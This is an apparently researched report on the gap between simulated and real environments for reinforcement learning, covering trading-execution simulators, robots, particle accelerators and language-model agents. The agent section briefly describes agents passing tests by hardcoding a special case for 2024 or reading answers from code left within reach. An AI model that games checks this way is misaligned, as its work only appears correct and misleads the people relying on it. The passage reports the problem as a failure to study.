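For example, suppose a fund has four hours to sell 40,000 shares. Every 1,000 shares it sells at the start of an hour lower the price of each share in that sale by 1 cent, and the effect is gone an hour later. Apart from this, the price moves randomly with a standard deviation of 50 cents an hour.

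| Shares sold at the start of each hour | Average cost of impact | Standard deviation of the proceeds | Average cost in a replay of recorded prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000, then none | $16,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 20,000, 10,000, 6,000, 4,000 | $5,520 | $11,400 | $0 |
| 10,000 every hour | $4,000 | $18,700 | $0 |

Almgren and Chriss proposed the standard way to choose among such schedules, which is to minimize

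E(x) + λV(x)

where E is the average cost of schedule x, V is the variance of that cost, and λ sets how strongly the seller dislikes risk. With λ = 0.00002, the middle schedule is the best of the three. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), who built a library of trading simulators called FinRL-Meta, caution that the model relies heavily on its assumptions about impact.

### Why replay makes trading look free

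The recorded prices occurred without the fund's orders. A replay credits every sale at the recorded price, so all three schedules have an average cost of zero, and a policy trained with any penalty for risk learns to sell everything at once. In the real market this costs $16,000, four times as much as selling evenly. A longer price record wouldn't help, because it would also leave out the effect of the fund's orders on the price.

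Replay also encourages overtrading. If a signal correctly predicts that a price will rise by 5 cents, buying 40,000 shares in a replay earns $2,000, and buying ten times as many earns $20,000. In a real market, if buying has the same impact as selling in the example, the 40,000 shares cost an extra 40 cents each and the trade loses $14,000.

A more careful replay uses the recorded order book to calculate which bids each sale would have used up. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) explains that such data can show this direct impact but not the indirect impact of other traders adjusting to the orders. The replay also requires an assumption about how quickly the book refills. *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss model for optimal trade execution* (2014) used Q-learning to adjust an Almgren-Chriss schedule to current spreads and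 volumes on the South African stock market. The adjustments reduced the shortfall against the starting price by up to 10.3% on average, but the test assumed that the book recovers after each trade.

### Impact formulas

The simplest simulator that responds to orders adds a price impact formula to a recorded or random price path. J.P. Morgan offers clients a tool of this kind. According to Euromoney's *The world's best bank for FX data and analytics*, the tool replays clients' currency orders with different settings and adjusts the results using the bank's own cost model.

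Olby, Bacalum and colleagues (2025), in *Right Place, Right Time*, fitted a common type of formula to Hang Seng index futures in Hong Kong:

price change = λQ^γ

Here λ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the λ used for risk, and Q is the excess of buying over selling in one second. The estimated γ is about 0.71, so doubling the excess moves the price about 63% more.

The simulator's designer uses the data to estimate the average price change that accompanies an imbalance, then assumes that the fund's own orders would have the same effect. This may be wrong, because traders often buy on good news that would have raised the price anyway, and the estimate includes that rise. The designer also has to decide how quickly the effect fades.

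A badly chosen formula for price impact can let a trader profit just by buying shares and selling them again. Suppose every order of n thousand shares permanently moves the price by √n cents. Buying 100,000 shares in 100 equal orders raises the price by $1.00, at an average of about 50 cents above the starting price. Selling them all in one order lowers the price by only 10 cents, for a profit of at least 39 cents a share. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) studies whether RL finds strategies of this type. Before training a policy on the formula, a designer should check that no such round trip makes a profit.

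### Agent-based markets

An agent-based simulator contains many artificial traders that send orders to an artificial exchange. When the policy sells, prices change because these traders respond. In ABIDES, a widely used example, some traders bet on prices returning to normal, some follow trends, and some act at random.

Engineers can adjust the simulated traders until the market matches real order rates, spreads and price movements. But they must assume the rules those traders follow, and two mixes of traders could match the same statistics yet respond differently to a large sale. Olby and colleagues note that nobody calibrates the ABIDES setting for impact directly.

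The choice of setup can affect which policy looks best. Bai and colleagues describe a policy trained in ABIDES that ended up selling equal amounts at equal intervals, a schedule known as TWAP (time-weighted average price). Hafsi and Vittori also trained a policy in ABIDES for *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and Olby and colleagues report that it did better than TWAP.

### Generative models of the order book

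A generative model produces the next order-book event from the current state of the book. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, built one from two years of data on four American stocks. They describe the book by its spread, the gap between the best bid and best offer, and by the imbalance between the numbers of shares waiting at those two prices. For each combination of spread and imbalance, they count how often traders add an order, cancel one or trade.

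These frequencies come from public data, but they depend only on the current order book. The basic model keeps no record of a large sale after it ends, so the price doesn't recover as it usually does in real markets. Noble and colleagues therefore make buying more likely after recent selling, and selling more likely after recent buying, with an effect that fades over time.

A firm can fit the strength of this effect to records of its own large orders. Noble and colleagues instead chose a theoretical curve, under which 41% of the peak impact remains ten minutes after a ten-minute order ends, and 21% remains after 50 minutes. When they fitted the decay to public trades, the impact faded more slowly over the first few minutes than it does under this curve. The simulated recovery is therefore partly assumed, although the rest of the model is based on a large amount of data.

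They then tested a strategy that trades on a predictive signal. As they allowed larger positions, its simulated profit kept rising without price impact but leveled off or fell with it.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Predictions and Control for Limit Order Books*, trained a neural network model of the order book on 61 days of data for one Hong Kong stock, using other traders' recorded trades as the actions. They then trained a trading policy entirely inside the model. Those traders chose when to trade, so the model may confuse the effect of a trade with the reason for it. The policy beat the average performance of two simpler strategies by roughly 10% to 30%.

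Wei and colleagues write that they evaluated the policy on historical data, although Bai and colleagues describe the result as performance in the real market. Wei and colleagues also assumed that every trade took place at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. The test could therefore show whether the policy predicted price movements, but not whether the model had learned how the policy's own trades move the price.

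### A selling policy tested in a simulated market

Olby and colleagues trained a policy to sell 5,000 index futures in 1,000 small orders over a day. Their agent-based simulator combined the fitted impact formula with several types of artificial trader. They trained the policy in a simulation of September 11, 2023, and tested it only in a simulation of the following day.

The policy receives no market information. It chooses the center and width of one or two peaks in selling activity, and the program randomly draws order times from those peaks. To measure impact, the researchers ran each simulation with and without the policy's orders, using the same random numbers. The difference in price between the two runs is impact, and the price movement that occurs without the orders is market risk. Their sum is slippage, the total cost relative to a reference price.

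The baselines were TWAP and VWAP (volume-weighted average price), which sells more when the market is busier. The results are averages over ten simulated runs, and lower numbers are better.

| Schedule | Market risk | Impact | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWAP | −8.47 | 42.57 | 34.09 |
| VWAP | −5.33 | 40.90 | 35.58 |
| *Trained to reduce slippage* | | | |
| One peak | −11.24 | 42.50 | 31.26 |
| Two peaks, one in each trading session | −14.42 | 45.40 | 30.98 |
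| Two peaks at any time | −28.75 | 48.54 | 19.79 |
| *Trained to reduce impact* | | | |
| One peak | −6.84 | 31.44 | 24.60 |
| Two peaks, one in each trading session | 0.85 | 29.69 | 30.54 |
| Two peaks at any time | −2.67 | 30.89 | 28.22 |

The policy with the lowest slippage had 42% less than TWAP, but it had more impact. Its whole advantage came from price movements that would have happened anyway. Because the policy fixes its schedule without seeing the market, it could gain from these movements only by selling at times of day when simulated prices happened to be favorable. Olby and colleagues also suspect that it used market risk as a shortcut. One test day is far too little to show that prices would be favorable at the same times on other days.

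The results are more convincing for the policies trained to reduce impact, which cut it by 26% to 30% compared with TWAP, mainly by selling around the busy period after lunch. However, the fitted exponent γ was nearly the same on the training day (0.707) and the test day (0.705), so the test provides little evidence of what would happen if the impact formula were wrong.

### A trading policy tested on recorded prices

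In *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, Zhang and Yu studied a different task, trading a fund that tracks the NASDAQ-100 index. They divided minute-by-minute prices from 2019 to 2024 into rising and falling periods and trained ten artificial traders, each to imitate ideal trades for one period. Another network combined the ten traders' actions into a price change. The RL policy then traded in this market, with its actions added to theirs.

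The combining network was fitted to real prices, which contain no response to an extra trader. The simulated response to the RL policy is therefore whatever the network happens to produce for unfamiliar inputs. The simulator also has no order book.

The test used 12 periods of recorded prices. The table compares the policy with buying and holding the fund and with a policy trained only by imitation.

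| | RL policy | Buy and hold | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return, all periods | 1.98% | 0.96% | −0.64% |
| Rising markets | 12.24% | 18.64% | 0.91% |
| Falling markets | −6.63% | −14.19% | −1.25% |
| Sideways markets | 0.32% | −1.56% | −1.57% |
| Average largest fall from a peak | 4.97% | 9.11% | 2.98% |

A policy trained with RL on historical data performed almost the same as buy and hold. The policy from the responsive simulator lost less in falling markets and gained less in rising ones, as would any investor who kept part of the money in cash. Keeping about 55% in the fund throughout would have produced a similar largest fall and an average return of about 0.5%. The policy's additional 1.5 percentage points of return could come from good timing, but 12 periods are too few to rule out luck. The test also doesn't show whether the simulator's market impact was realistic, because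 recorded prices can't respond to trades.

### Evidence from live trading

Banks have used RL to execute real orders, but they have published little evidence of how well it works. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017) reported that after a successful European trial, J.P. Morgan planned a worldwide release of LOXM, a system trained with deep RL on billions of historical and simulated trades. Human Resources Online quotes a J.P. Morgan executive who called LOXM's prices "significantly better" than the benchmark, but the article gives no figures.

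The Canadian bank RBC has offered an RL system called Aiden to clients in North America since 2020, and later extended it to Europe. Hilton, who works for RBC, writes in *RBC's Aiden VWAP* that Aiden uses more than 200 inputs and explores new trading patterns within set limits. The article gives no measured results.

A live system can also fail for reasons other than cost. *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank phased out a machine-learning model for currency orders because of its complexity and problems interpreting data.

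More precise figures come from simulations. For example, CFA Institute describes an RL policy that beat TWAP in about two-thirds of simulations, with an average saving of about 0.2% of the order's value. Without a randomized comparison on real orders, nobody outside these banks can tell how much of such a saving would carry over to the market.

### Other traders adapt, and markets change

A policy that works can attract traders who exploit it. Suppose the fund always sells 10,000 shares on the hour. A trader who notices this can sell 2,000 shares just beforehand and buy them back after the fund has lowered the price. At the price impact in the first example, the trader's early sale would cost the fund another 2 cents a share, or $200 each hour. The artificial traders in most simulators react to prices but follow fixed rules, so they would never learn to exploit the pattern.

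Competition also makes a good signal harder to use. Noble and colleagues found that about 25% of order-book events came too soon after the previous event to be a response to it. Some of these are races, in which several firms act on the same signal. The researchers expect a stronger signal to attract more competitors, so a simulator that fills every order overestimates the chance of a fill most when the signal looks best. Public data do not include the orders that lost these races, so a firm needs records of its own missed orders to estimate its chance of winning.

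Markets change even when they aren't reacting to the policy's trades. When Noble and colleagues refitted their model to four separate half-years, the mix of events hardly changed, but the time between events did. Over two days, one parameter in Olby and colleagues' simulator fell from 0.219 to 0.0368, although some of the drop could be noise in the fit. Refitting on recent data keeps a simulator current but leaves fewer samples to fit it to. Across published studies, Bai and colleagues found no clear relationship between the length of the training period and performance. They also found no finance RL study that formally addressed changing markets.

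### What a firm can learn from small real orders

Small orders limit the possible loss and provide data that no replay contains. A firm can measure how often its limit orders trade, how long its messages take, how much of the spread it pays and how quickly the book refills. It can then check whether the simulator predicts these quantities for the same orders.

The firm should choose the times and directions of some test orders at random. These orders are then unrelated to news, so the average price movement in the direction of the trade measures their impact. The firm should also randomly assign ordinary client orders to the old and new policies, within tight limits on size.

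Detecting a small difference in cost between two policies takes many orders. Suppose the cost per order has a standard deviation of 50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), mostly because the whole market moves. Detecting a saving of 1 basis point with 80% power then takes about 39,000 orders for each policy. If subtracting the movement of a related index reduces the standard deviation to 10 basis points, about 1,570 orders for each policy are enough.

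Small orders provide little information about the impact of large ones. Suppose an order for 1,000 shares has an impact of 1 basis point. An order for 100,000 shares would then have an impact of 10 basis points if the exponent γ is 0.5, 25 if it is 0.7 and 100 if it is 1. At 2,000 shares, exponents of 0.5 and 0.7 give impacts of 1.4 and 1.6 basis points, and telling them apart would take about 18,000 orders even with the lower variation.

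The firm therefore has to increase order sizes gradually and compare predicted with measured impact at each step. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 shares takes about seven doublings. The firm should also keep some orders on the old policy after reaching full size, because other traders have little reason to exploit a policy until its orders are large.

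## Control: robots and industrial machines

Training in simulation has gone much further with machines than with markets, because machines obey known physical laws and their owners can usually repeat an experiment. Walking is the clearest success. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported in September 2026 that nearly every company making a humanoid robot teaches it to walk with RL in a simulator. Handling objects has proved harder, and some of the best results come from robots that learn from real trials.

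### Why walking is easier to simulate than hammering

A simulator for walking mainly has to describe the robot's own body, which engineers can measure, because the floor stays still. As a robotics executive quoted in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) says, "the floor doesn't do anything." A simulator for hammering also has to model how the hammer moves in the robot's hand, which depends on the forces and friction between them.

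Suppose two robot fingers hold a half-kilogram hammer by squeezing its handle from opposite sides. Friction has to support the hammer's weight of 4.9 newtons, so each finger must press with at least 4.9/(2μ) newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, 4.9 newtons per finger is enough, and a policy might learn to press with 5.5. If μ is really 0.4, each finger needs 6.1 newtons and the robot drops the hammer. The same error would hardly affect a walking robot whose feet push sideways with at most a quarter of their downward force, because its feet would slip only if μ fell below 0.25.

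Real contact also involves more than one coefficient. Aljalbout and colleagues note that materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and surfaces switch between sticking, slipping and separating.

Fast feedback helps a walking robot cope with small errors. Sensors in its joints and body measure its posture directly, and a policy that acts 50 times a second can often correct a poor step before the robot falls. A robot hand, by contrast, usually has to find the object with cameras, and its own fingers may block the view just as they make contact.

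Objects vary far more than floors do. A program can generate thousands of simulated terrains from the same physics, but a rope, a half-full glass of wine and a balloon each move in a different way. Lee gives these three as examples of objects that nobody can simulate well enough.

Walking is also easy to reward, because the robot can earn points at every time step for moving at the commanded speed and lose points for falling. A robot that moves at random, however, may never hammer in a nail. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which RL could not learn to hammer in simulation from a reward for the finished job alone, a problem that even a perfect simulator would not have solved. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, training took 50 hours and produced an awkward technique. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours and produced a better one.

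### Four parts of the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the differences between simulated and real machines by source. The table gives a typical symptom and remedy for each.

| Part | Typical mismatch | Symptom on the real machine | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Simulated parts are perfectly rigid, and contact follows simple rules | Movements overshoot, or objects slip from the grip | Fit the simulator to measurements and vary what remains uncertain |
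| Actuators and delays | Simulated motors deliver the commanded force at once | Movements are late, jerky or unstable, especially at high speed | Measure the motors' limits and delays, or improve the low-level control |
| Sensing | Simulated images and measurements are too clean | The robot misjudges where objects are | Use inputs that simulators reproduce well, such as depth, and add realistic noise |
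| Task definition | The simulated reward or reset relies on information or actions unavailable in reality | Real scores differ from simulated ones even if the physics is right | Define the task with signals the robot can measure, and simulate its safety limits |

Small delays matter when a machine moves quickly. If a joint turns at 5 radians a second, a delay of 20 milliseconds leaves it 0.1 radians, or nearly 6°, from its last measured position. Motors also have limits that a simple simulator omits. *Booster Lab* (2026) measured how the torque (turning force) of a humanoid's motors falls at high speed, and gave the simulated motors matching limits. It also added the inertia of each motor's spinning rotor, which the gears multiply by the square of the gear ratio. With a ratio of 20, the rotor adds 400 times its own inertia to the joint.

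*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) instead changes the controllers on the real motors so that the motors respond like the simulated ones. It tests this on machines ranging from a single joint to a walking humanoid.

Sensor errors are hard to imitate because they follow patterns. A real depth camera tends to lose data at the edges of objects, and its errors vary with distance and surface. Simulators often add random noise of the same size everywhere, which doesn't prepare a policy for missing data at edges.

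The task definition can go wrong in walking because the usual reward depends on the robot's speed, which a simulator provides exactly but a real robot can't measure directly with its onboard sensors. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) replaced it with a reward based on acceleration, which a small onboard sensor can measure. The robot estimates its speed by adding up its accelerations over time. So far they have tested this only in simulation, with a perfect sensor. On a real robot, a constant sensor error of 0.05 meters per second squared would add up to a speed error of 0.6 meters per second over a 12-second episode, more than the commanded walking speed of 0.5.

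### Years of simulated walking

Controllers trained in simulators ran fast machines before humanoids became common. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues used simulated training to control the plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. Aljalbout and colleagues say such training played a key role in drones that outperformed human champions at racing, a result from 2023.

Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company trained its Figure 02 humanoid to walk. A GPU simulated thousands of robots at once, each with different physical parameters, and produced years of experience in a few hours. The simulated robots crossed varied terrain and dealt with trips, slips, shoves and changes in their motors. They earned rewards for moving at the right speed, saving power and staying close to reference movements of a walking person. The policy then ran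 on real robots without further training.

The transfer method combined domain randomization with a control loop that measures the torque at each joint and corrects it at least a thousand times a second. If a policy acts 50 times a second, such a loop can make 20 corrections between decisions, which removes much of the error from simulating the motors before the policy has to respond to it.

Ten Figure 02 robots walked with the same network and no individual adjustments. This is good evidence that the policy tolerates small differences between robots. But Figure doesn't report the number of trials or falls, so outsiders can't estimate how often the policy fails.

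Training has since become faster and needs less hardware. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies in 15 minutes on a single GPU and ran them on two models of humanoid robot. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wang and Bellinger (2026) trained a four-legged robot in under 20 minutes. It then walked on several kinds of real ground, including at a facility that imitates the Moon's surface.

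### Tuning particle accelerators

A particle accelerator steers and focuses its beam with magnets, which operators have to readjust as conditions change. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) surveys attempts to automate this. In one, Kaiser, Stein and Eichler trained three policies for millions of simulated time steps, then used them without further training on ARES, an accelerator at the German laboratory DESY.

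The policies could not observe two important facts: the properties of the incoming beam and how far each magnet was out of position. The simulator therefore drew both at random for every episode. At each step, a policy saw the current magnet settings, the measured beam and the operator's target, and chose small changes to the settings. The reward was

r = ln(old error) − ln(new error)

with any negative reward doubled. Halving the error earned 0.69 points whether the beam was far from the target or close to it, and doubling the error cost 1.39.

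On the real accelerator, the policies had a smaller median error than a standard search method called Nelder–Mead, though that method ran for fewer steps than in simulation because beam time was limited. Two experienced operators reached a slightly smaller final error than the policies but took about ten times as long.

As in the earlier control example, feedback meant the simulator didn't need to be exact. If the real magnets are 20% weaker than the simulated ones, each correction meant to remove all the remaining error still removes 80% of it.

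In an earlier test on the AWAKE experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, Kain and colleagues compared training in simulation with training on the real machine. Training a policy on the machine to adjust 11 settings took about 350 iterations, or half an hour of beam time. A policy trained only in simulation worked equally well, reducing the beam's typical error to less than 2 millimeters in one or two steps. Simulation saved beam time but wasn't necessary, because the reward measured the beam's error after every action and a good policy needed only a few actions.

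Even an accurate policy can go out of date. On another part of AWAKE, policies tested weeks or months after training needed more steps or failed, because the relationship between the settings and the beam had changed. Researchers at the NSLS-II storage ring in the United States handled such changes by refitting a learned model to the machine's current state. Their policy reduced the beam's alignment error to about 1 micrometer, compared with 5 micrometers for the standard correction.

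### Handling objects after simulated training

Policies trained in simulation can now handle some real objects well. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) describes a policy that grasps objects with different robot hands. In the simulator, this policy receives information about the object that no real robot has. A second policy, which uses only depth cameras and joint sensors, learns to copy the actions the first would take in the states the second reaches.

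The second policy then ran on a real arm without training on any real data. It put the object in a basket in 23 of 25 trials with a hand that had been part of the simulated training, and in 17 of 25 with a hand that the original policy had never used. The policy only had to grasp the object, because a fixed program lifted and carried it. With only 25 trials per hand, chance could explain the difference between them.

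Other results show that a high score in simulation can be a poor guide to real performance. *SimRetract* (2026) trained a robot to take over from a surgeon in holding a retractor, an instrument that keeps a surgical wound open. *RESET* (2026) ran the same kind of control programs on several robots. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compared ways of randomizing a simulator. SimRetract's policies learned from simulated demonstrations and RESET tested programs, so neither measures RL directly, but both faced the same differences between simulation and reality.

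| Task and setup | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a retractor, with a mask marking the instrument in the image | 94% | 90% |
| The same, without the mask | 88% | 22% |
| Eight tasks on a fixed two-armed robot (Dual-arm Franka) | 96% | 95% |
| Four tasks on a humanoid (Unitree G1) | 84% | 33% |
| Stacking, with ordinary domain randomization | 88.5% | 58.3% |
| Stacking, with a large pretrained model guiding the randomization | 93.1% | 85.7% |

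Simulated scores range from 84% to 96%, while real scores range from 22% to 95%. The mask raised SimRetract's success rate by only 6 percentage points in simulation but by 68 in reality, so an engineer who relied on the simulator might have removed the mask to save work.

Guidance from people can also help policies transfer. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) starts from a single video of a person doing the task and reports 95.7% average success on seven real tasks that require skilled finger movements. When trained with RL alone, a policy that controlled only the fingers succeeded in 16 of 35 real trials, and one that also controlled the arm succeeded in 1 of 33. These results fit the earlier argument that a wider choice of policies lets training exploit more simulator errors, though learning to move an arm and fingers together is also harder.

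### What makes a simulator good enough

The successful simulators modeled a small part of the world accurately. ARES had a well-understood beamline, and Figure had a body of its own design and a stationary floor. Both randomized the quantities that engineers couldn't measure and let the real machine correct errors as it ran. RESET's most reliable arms were fixed in place, had a long reach and could locate objects accurately.

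A simulator also doesn't need to be as accurate when the machine can recover from its mistakes. An accelerator policy can try again after undershooting, but a robot that knocks over a cup usually can't. Handling objects therefore requires either a much better model of contact or a policy that approaches the object slowly enough to correct the robot's position before touching it. SimRetract's results support this caution, since removing the smoothing from its movements lowered success by 8 points in simulation and 36 in reality.

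### Learning on the real robot

The best argument for training on real robots is that it avoids a simulator's errors in contact, friction and motor delays. It also takes much less time than it used to. *Physical AI* describes SERL, a system that learned to assemble parts, route cables and move objects in 25 to 50 minutes per task, with nearly perfect success.

Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, report some of the strongest results. They started with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained it further on demonstrations where necessary, until it succeeded in roughly 40% of attempts or more, and then improved it with RL:

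1. The VLA proposes several short sequences of movements.
2. A small second network suggests a limited change to each one.
3. A value function scores the original and changed sequences, and the robot carries out the best.
4. A person can take over the controls to correct a mistake, and the correction becomes training data.
5. A program gives a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise.

The eight tasks included flipping a plastic egg with a spatula, pocketing a pool ball and plugging in a string of lights. Before RL, the models succeeded in an average of 20.5 out of 30 trials. After an average of 19.1 minutes of real-world practice per task, they succeeded in all 30 trials on every task. At ten decisions a second, 19.1 minutes is about 11,500 time steps, nearly a thousand times fewer than the low end of NVIDIA's range for a typical RL training run.

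Much of that saving came from the starting policy, which already succeeded often enough to learn from its rewards. On four of the tasks, Dong and colleagues also tested HIL-SERL, which uses human corrections but doesn't start from a VLA. It averaged 5.5 successes out of 30 with the standard amount of data.

The 19.1 minutes do not include people's time. The method needed someone to give corrections, most often early in training, and on some tasks to reset the scene after each attempt. In *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence learned to insert an Ethernet plug from 15 minutes of robot data, but the session lasted two hours because of resets and other delays.

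That system sped up the most precise part of the task. The median attempt took 66 time steps (1.3 seconds at 50 steps a second), compared with 228 (4.6 seconds) before RL and 146 (2.9 seconds) for a person controlling the robot. The technical paper, *RL Token* (2026), describes four tasks that each used one to ten hours of human demonstrations, then 400 to 1,000 RL episodes containing 15 minutes to five hours of robot data.

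Physical Intelligence shortened the problem in two ways. RL controlled only the critical phase of each task, such as the insertion, which lasted 250 to 1,000 time steps. The policy also chose actions for ten steps at a time, so it made only 25 to 100 decisions. Two methods that chose each action separately failed to learn the Ethernet task. When the robot carried out a whole task, RL still raised success by 40% with a screwdriver and 60% with a zip tie, but success was lower than on the critical phase alone because earlier mistakes carried over.

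Training on real hardware can also make robots very reliable. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained policies by imitation, which alone averaged 45% or 68% success depending on the type of camera input. Repeated training on recordings of the robot's own attempts raised the average to 91.8%, and a short final stage of RL on the robot dealt with the remaining failures. The finished policies succeeded in all 1,000 test episodes across eight tasks, including folding towels and boxes, and a robot served orange juice in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. If the trials were independent, 1,000 successes would support an average failure rate below 0.3%, though no single task had more than about 250 trials.

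Training on physical hardware suits a robot arm better than a humanoid learning to walk. Four-legged robots have learned to walk on hardware within minutes, according to Bohlinger and Peters, but two-legged ones fall far more often. Even with their efficient method, a simulated humanoid fell about 440 times while learning from 13 minutes of experience, or about once every two seconds. If standing a real robot back up took a minute each time, the falls would add more than seven hours to the training, as well as damaging the robot.

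### The dispute over simulated and real data

Researchers disagree about whether general-purpose robots will learn mainly from RL in simulation or from real data. Lee expects simulation to remain inadequate for most valuable work because that work involves objects that are hard to model. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were also doubtful about simulation. Two Physical Intelligence researchers consider real experience essential for RL, according to Sequoia Capital's summary of their position in *Training General Robots for Any Task*.

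Optimists such as Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, argue that a model trained to adapt to enough different simulated worlds and robot bodies will also adapt to the real world, even if the simulated physics is inaccurate. Skild's walking policy offers some support for this. After training for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, it could control a four-legged robot even when engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

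The Allen Institute for AI trained a model to handle objects using 5,704 hours of simulated robot movements in 94,200 environments. The model completed several real-world tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers limited the work to rigid and hinged objects, and described tight insertions, cloth, rope and food as an open challenge. Dong and colleagues and Lei and colleagues succeeded at insertion and cloth folding with practice on real robots, so the evidence currently favors real data for the tasks where simulators are weakest.

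But real data is scarce. The largest open dataset of robot demonstrations has only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that people can't keep correcting robots by hand on every new task, and expects robots to learn first by imitation and then by RL in conventional simulators built from real data.

Simulated data can also be slow to collect. For three tasks in which a humanoid moves around and handles objects, *Zero-HLM* (2026) collected simulated demonstrations only 1.8 times as fast, on average, as people could by controlling a real robot. That speedup is much smaller than for walking, where simulators can fit years of practice into a few hours. Between a quarter and a third of the simulated attempts at the three tasks succeeded.

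Combining simulated and real data often works better than using simulated data alone. In *DEXTERA* (2026), three types of policy trained only on simulated data succeeded in 16% to 37% of real trials. Adding a limited number of real demonstrations raised the success rates to between 56% and 68%. These gains came mostly from imitation, so they don't show how much of the later RL should happen in simulation.

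*What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) warns that a policy trained in simulation can lose skills if its training simply continues on hardware. Mixing in simulated episodes during fine-tuning can help prevent this.

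## Language-model agents trained in simulated environments

A language-model agent does a task by using tools. It might look up an order, click a button on a web page or run a program, and it reads each result before choosing its next action. Training such agents with RL takes a lot of computation and provides little feedback. Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, assumes in its essay *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that an agent attempts each task 64 times and uses an average of 500,000 tokens per attempt. If each attempt receives only a pass or fail, those 32 million tokens produce at most 64 bits of feedback and cost $480 by Mechanize's estimate.

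The real world is also a poor place to practice. An airline can't let a half-trained agent learn by changing passengers' bookings. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) adds that some actions on real websites, such as deleting an item, are irreversible, and that most sites have no reliable way to start over. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without internet access, and it has built a fake internet for its agents (Pearl, *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents*, 2026).

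### Copied software and invented tasks

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in early 2026 about the environments that AI companies buy or build. Typical examples are working copies of Airbnb, Excel and Slack, each with a set of tasks and a grader. In the Airbnb copy, an agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and a program checks the answer. According to SemiAnalysis, a copied website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One interviewee put a good copy of Slack at around $300,000. Each task costs another $200 to $2,000. Buyers often want the current model to pass each task at least 2% or 3% of the time, because the model learns nothing from a task it always fails.

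Startups are now simulating whole workplaces. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports on one that builds simulated jobs for agents. A cheaper method is to use a second language model to simulate the software. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) shows that a model can generate realistic tool responses from a description of the tools and an example episode, without access to the real system.

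The quality of these environments varies widely. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that factual errors and contradictions in a synthetic environment can teach an agent habits that fail elsewhere.

### Four parts of the gap

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that these failures are the same sim-to-real gap that roboticists already know, and classifies the failures by the parts of a Markov decision process.

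| Part | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: what the agent reads | Customers write in English | A customer writes in Chinese, and the agent enters Chinese words where the booking system expects English |
| Action: what the agent can do | Every tool has its own name | Two tools share a name, and one has the wrong instructions |
| Transition: what happens next | A patient customer supplies the order number at once | A real customer leaves it out and gets annoyed, or the server times out |
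| Reward: what counts as success | The tests pass | The program also has to work in cases nobody tested |

A test suite can accept a wrong fix. Suppose a program miscalculates delivery dates in leap years, and the tests check only 2024. An agent can pass by adding a special rule for 2024, and the program will fail again in 2028. Barber and Denain's interviewees also worry about agents that find the answer in a later version of the code, if the developer has left one where the agent can read it.

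Liu, Chen and colleagues cite results in which switching requests from English to Chinese raised GPT-5's error rate on tool calls from 13.5% to 28.5%, and a Qwen model's from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models usually interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in the tool's fields in the wrong language.

Researchers disagree about which part matters most, largely because they test different things. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) altered 199 short tool-use tasks in 22 ways and ran them on 21 models. Typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while tool sets that were confusing mostly lowered it by 10 to 20. An error message after the first tool call lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading information about tools, such as "Budget" in the name of an expensive one, lowered it by about 40. The paper classifies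 misleading tool information as a reward error, although the changes are in text that the agent reads and the scoring rule stays the same.

The order of the faults by harm was different on phones. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) added pop-ups, delays and layout changes to a standard test of agents that operate Android apps. Eight agents lost 13 to 36 points. Changes to the display lowered scores most consistently, because the agents kept tapping where a button used to be. Delayed or ignored taps lowered scores least, because the agents tapped again. Both studies added artificial faults to a simulated environment, so they show which faults an agent can't handle but not how often it will encounter them in real use.

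### Simulated customers are too easy

The user an agent talks to is harder to simulate than the software it operates. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

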